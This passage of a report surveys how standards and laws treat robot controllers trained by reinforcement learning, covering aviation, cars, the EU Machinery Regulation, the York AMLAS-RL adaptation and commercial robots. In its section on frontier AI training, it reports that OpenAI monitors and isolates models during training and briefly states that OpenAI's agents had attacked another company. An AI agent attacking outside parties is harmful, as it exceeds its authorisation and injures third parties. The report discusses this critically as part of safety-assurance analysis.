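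SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aerospace standards, have been preparing a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324. It was still a draft in 2025, and its first issue was limited to supervised models trained before service. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap likewise separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed, from "learning" AI, which changes in use. A company seeking approval for an autopilot trained by reinforcement learning would have to negotiate with the authority case by case.

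Wording can exclude reinforcement learning unintentionally. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional body, publishes assurance objectives for autonomous systems. One of them used to refer to "training, test and verification data", which implied supervised learning. The editors changed it to "Operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated", so it now also applies to reinforcement learning. The objective is no easier to meet, but developers can now tell what it means for a policy.

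The rules for cars leave more to the developer. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles published in December 2024, requires developers to argue that their AI is safe, and much of that argument concerns the quality of their data sets. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case and lists the topics it must cover, but doesn't prescribe how to argue each one. It also comes with a warning that conforming to it does not guarantee a safe vehicle. Neither document bars a controller because of how it was made. Leaving the argument to developers suits a new technology, but it means that two assessors can reach different conclusions about the same controller.

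### Adapting AMLAS to reinforcement learning

AMLAS, the University of York's assurance procedure, is also guidance and was designed for supervised learning. Its six stages run from defining the safety requirements to deploying the model. Imrie and colleagues, also at York, found that it did not apply directly to reinforcement learning and published an adaptation, AMLAS-RL, in July 2025.

The third stage changed most. In the original procedure it produces data sets for training, testing and verification. A reinforcement learner generates its own data as it acts, so AMLAS-RL replaces the data sets with plans for each activity. The qualities York wanted in data now apply to the simulator, which must be accurate and cover the conditions the robot will meet. An independent team writes the verification plan, and the developers don't see it, so they can't tune the policy to the final tests, even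 unintentionally.

The safety requirements also change. Developers can set an acceptable rate of missed detections for a network that recognises pedestrians, but Imrie and colleagues point out that a single command from a policy is often neither safe nor unsafe by itself, because the danger depends on what follows. The requirements for the policy therefore overlap with those for the whole robot, and an assessor has to judge sequences of commands.

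Their delivery vehicle also shows what a formal method can add. Besides running ordinary trials, the verification team built a simplified model of the vehicle's journeys, using 5,000 trials to estimate how often it passed from one state to another, such as from open ground into an unsafe zone. A model-checking program then calculated that the vehicle would reach its goal in 60.4% of missions, collide in 5.8%, and spend an average of 17.52 time steps in unsafe zones. By these figures, it met all three requirements.

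The calculation was deductive, but its inputs came from trials, so the conclusion was no more certain than they were. It also described the average mission, which concealed failures found in separate trials that started the vehicle near the obstacle. The published formulas also swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so the first property, as printed, requires a collision in at least 60% of missions. The results show that the team checked what it intended to check, but an assessor who accepted the word "formal" without reading the property would have missed the error.

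Imrie and colleagues cite one safety case for a reinforcement-learned component on a physical machine, a small laboratory vehicle called the Quanser QCar. The safety case applies three of the AMLAS stages to an existing policy. This is useful practice, but a long way from approval for public use. The York team plans next to repeat its own example on a physical robot.

### Safety during training

Most of these rules concern a finished controller, but a reinforcement learner can do harm during training because it learns by trying actions. TR 5469 calls this the problem of safe exploration, and gives the example of a program that tries random settings on a live industrial process. Somebody may get hurt if developers allow dangerous actions on a real machine, but if they forbid all such actions, the policy learns little about what makes an action dangerous. Training in simulation avoids the physical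 danger but leaves the doubts about the simulator.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a post of 28 September 2026, applies safety cases to the training process. OpenAI proposed that developers of the most capable AI models should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested using safety cases for decisions about development, including training, whereas Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe them in the traditional way, as arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability adds its own complexity. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report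 for a Chinese financial news site, a second member of staff writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, each senior reviewer can veto the run, and training stops automatically if nobody answers a priority alert in time. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing releases. OpenAI says it relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less sure how a model will behave. As with the hospital robot's monitor, much of the argument concerns the enclosure rather than the system that is learning. But OpenAI is assessing its own work under its own guidelines, and no outside regulator has to approve the result.

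### What the law requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces an older directive. Manufacturers may certify most machinery themselves, but they must go to a notified body for safety components and built-in systems that use machine learning, have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and perform a safety function. A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products.

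The category depends on what the learned part does. If a laser scanner stops the hospital robot whatever the policy commands, the scanner performs the safety function, and the policy need not trigger the outside assessment. If the policy controls the braking and keeps learning in the hospital, the manufacturer needs a notified body. The category of a frozen policy is less clear, because the Regulation does not define "self-evolving". One could argue that such a policy stopped evolving before it went on sale.

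Machines that evolve must meet further conditions. Their control systems must keep them within their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at any time. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that could arise from the machine's intended evolution. Where software performs a safety function, the machine must record data about its safety decisions, and the data must be kept for at least a year. European law will thus allow a safety function to learn in service under these conditions, whereas TR 5469 restricts such learning to systems that cannot affect a safety function. The technical literature gives a notified body little support for approving a safety function that learns in service.

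Laws on driverless cars focus on results. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, whose vehicle regulations also apply in many countries outside Europe, has drafted global rules for automated driving systems. Its working party approved the text in January 2026, and planned a final vote for June and entry into force in early 2027. Under the draft, a manufacturer needs an audited system for managing safety, a safety case, and results from track and road tests. It must also monitor its cars in service and report what goes wrong. The draft doesn't prescribe how to produce the controller.

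Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024. It requires the government to publish safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act doesn't distinguish between learned and derived controllers. As of June 2025, the government planned to put the full scheme into effect in the second half of 2027.

### Learned controllers at work

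Companies already sell robots that walk with the help of reinforcement learning. Boston Dynamics explained in 2024 that its four-legged robot Spot combines a learned policy with a model-based controller. The policy, trained in simulation, chooses settings for the controller, which then works out how to move the legs. This design is a compromise between learning and deductive design, but its purpose was to stop Spot from slipping and falling. The company protects bystanders by telling them to stay two metres away.

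The Swiss company ANYbotics uses a policy trained by reinforcement learning to walk its inspection robot, ANYmal, over stairs and rough ground. One version of the robot is certified for use in explosive atmospheres. The certification is based on evidence that the robot's electrical parts won't ignite gas, and doesn't cover where the policy will place the robot's feet.

Digit, a humanoid robot from Agility Robotics, has moved containers in a warehouse in Georgia, USA, since 2024. Agility also trains controllers for it by reinforcement learning in simulation. Digit has worked in an area separated from people, which is more important for a two-legged robot because it may fall on somebody if its power is cut. An international committee has been drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively.

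In all three cases, distance or barriers are mainly what keep people safe. The hospital could copy Digit's arrangement only by closing the corridor. The deployments are good evidence that learned controllers work well enough for customers to buy them and that rules do not keep them off the market, but not that an assessor would accept a learned policy as the safeguard against injury.

Assessors who work on hazardous sites favour a similar division of labour. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a September 2024 workshop with six British bodies, including the regulators for nuclear power, aviation and workplace safety. For an autonomous inspection robot, the participants expected tests to show that the AI and the safety system are independent of each other, and that human operators can step in. In the nuclear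 example they discussed, a wheeled robot inspects a room containing radioactive material. A separate, formally verified program runs beside the robot's ordinary control software, checking for breaches of the safety rules and correcting them.

### Forbidden, discouraged and expensive

None of these rules bans a controller because evolution or reinforcement learning produced it. The closest thing to a ban is in a non-binding technical report, and it concerns safety functions that keep learning in service. Aviation has no established route to approval for reinforcement learning, which may amount to a ban for a small company. In other fields, the obstacle is mostly the cost of producing evidence.

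The cost of this evidence depends on whether developers can gather it in a simulator or need a physical robot. The York exercise used 6,750 trials after training, counting the developers' own tests, the verification trials and the runs for the simplified model. Running them in a simulator costs almost nothing. Running them on a physical robot would take more than 560 hours at five minutes each, and the developers would have to repeat at least some of them whenever they retrained the policy. The manufacturer would also have to pay a notified body's fees. It can avoid much of this expense by giving the safety function to a laser scanner, so the rules push developers towards containment.

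Some specialists want the rules to more openly discourage learning. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), a white paper on robots in hazardous environments, compares choosing a technique to choosing a programming language for a safety-critical system. It says that developers should give weight to how easily they can verify and understand the result, and that some other forms of AI are likely to be easier to verify than machine learning. If developers do use a learned component, a "governor" that engineers can analyse more easily should check its output before it reaches the motors. This is close to Harper's view, except that it leaves room for the learned component.

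Not all developers regard the burden as wasteful. Imrie and colleagues argue that settling the requirements before training can save work, because a team that trains a policy first may discover only afterwards that its requirements were inadequate or its operating conditions too broad. Abeywickrama and colleagues report that participants in the Manchester workshop were also strongly willing to design robots for assurance from the start, although people who attend a workshop on safety assurance are likely to favor assurance. When discussing railway robots, the participants complained that the lack of established standards makes approval harder.

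Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimates its monitoring adds 20% to the computing it covers, and that tighter security caused significant costs and delays. OpenAI considers the greater confidence worth this burden, but it reached that view after its own agents had attacked another company. A robot maker with a clean record may be harder to convince.

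The workshop's participants also thought the amount of evidence should be proportional to the complexity of the robot's task. By that principle, a hospital robot that moves at 0.3 metres per second behind a laser scanner should not need as much evidence as one that lifts patients. IEC 61508 makes a similar allowance through its risk-based integrity levels. But under TR 5469, a system needs the same level of safety whether or not it uses AI. A developer who chooses a learned controller may therefore have to spend more to reach that level than a competitor who uses a conventional one, and an assessor has no reason to lower the level just because the evidence is hard to get.
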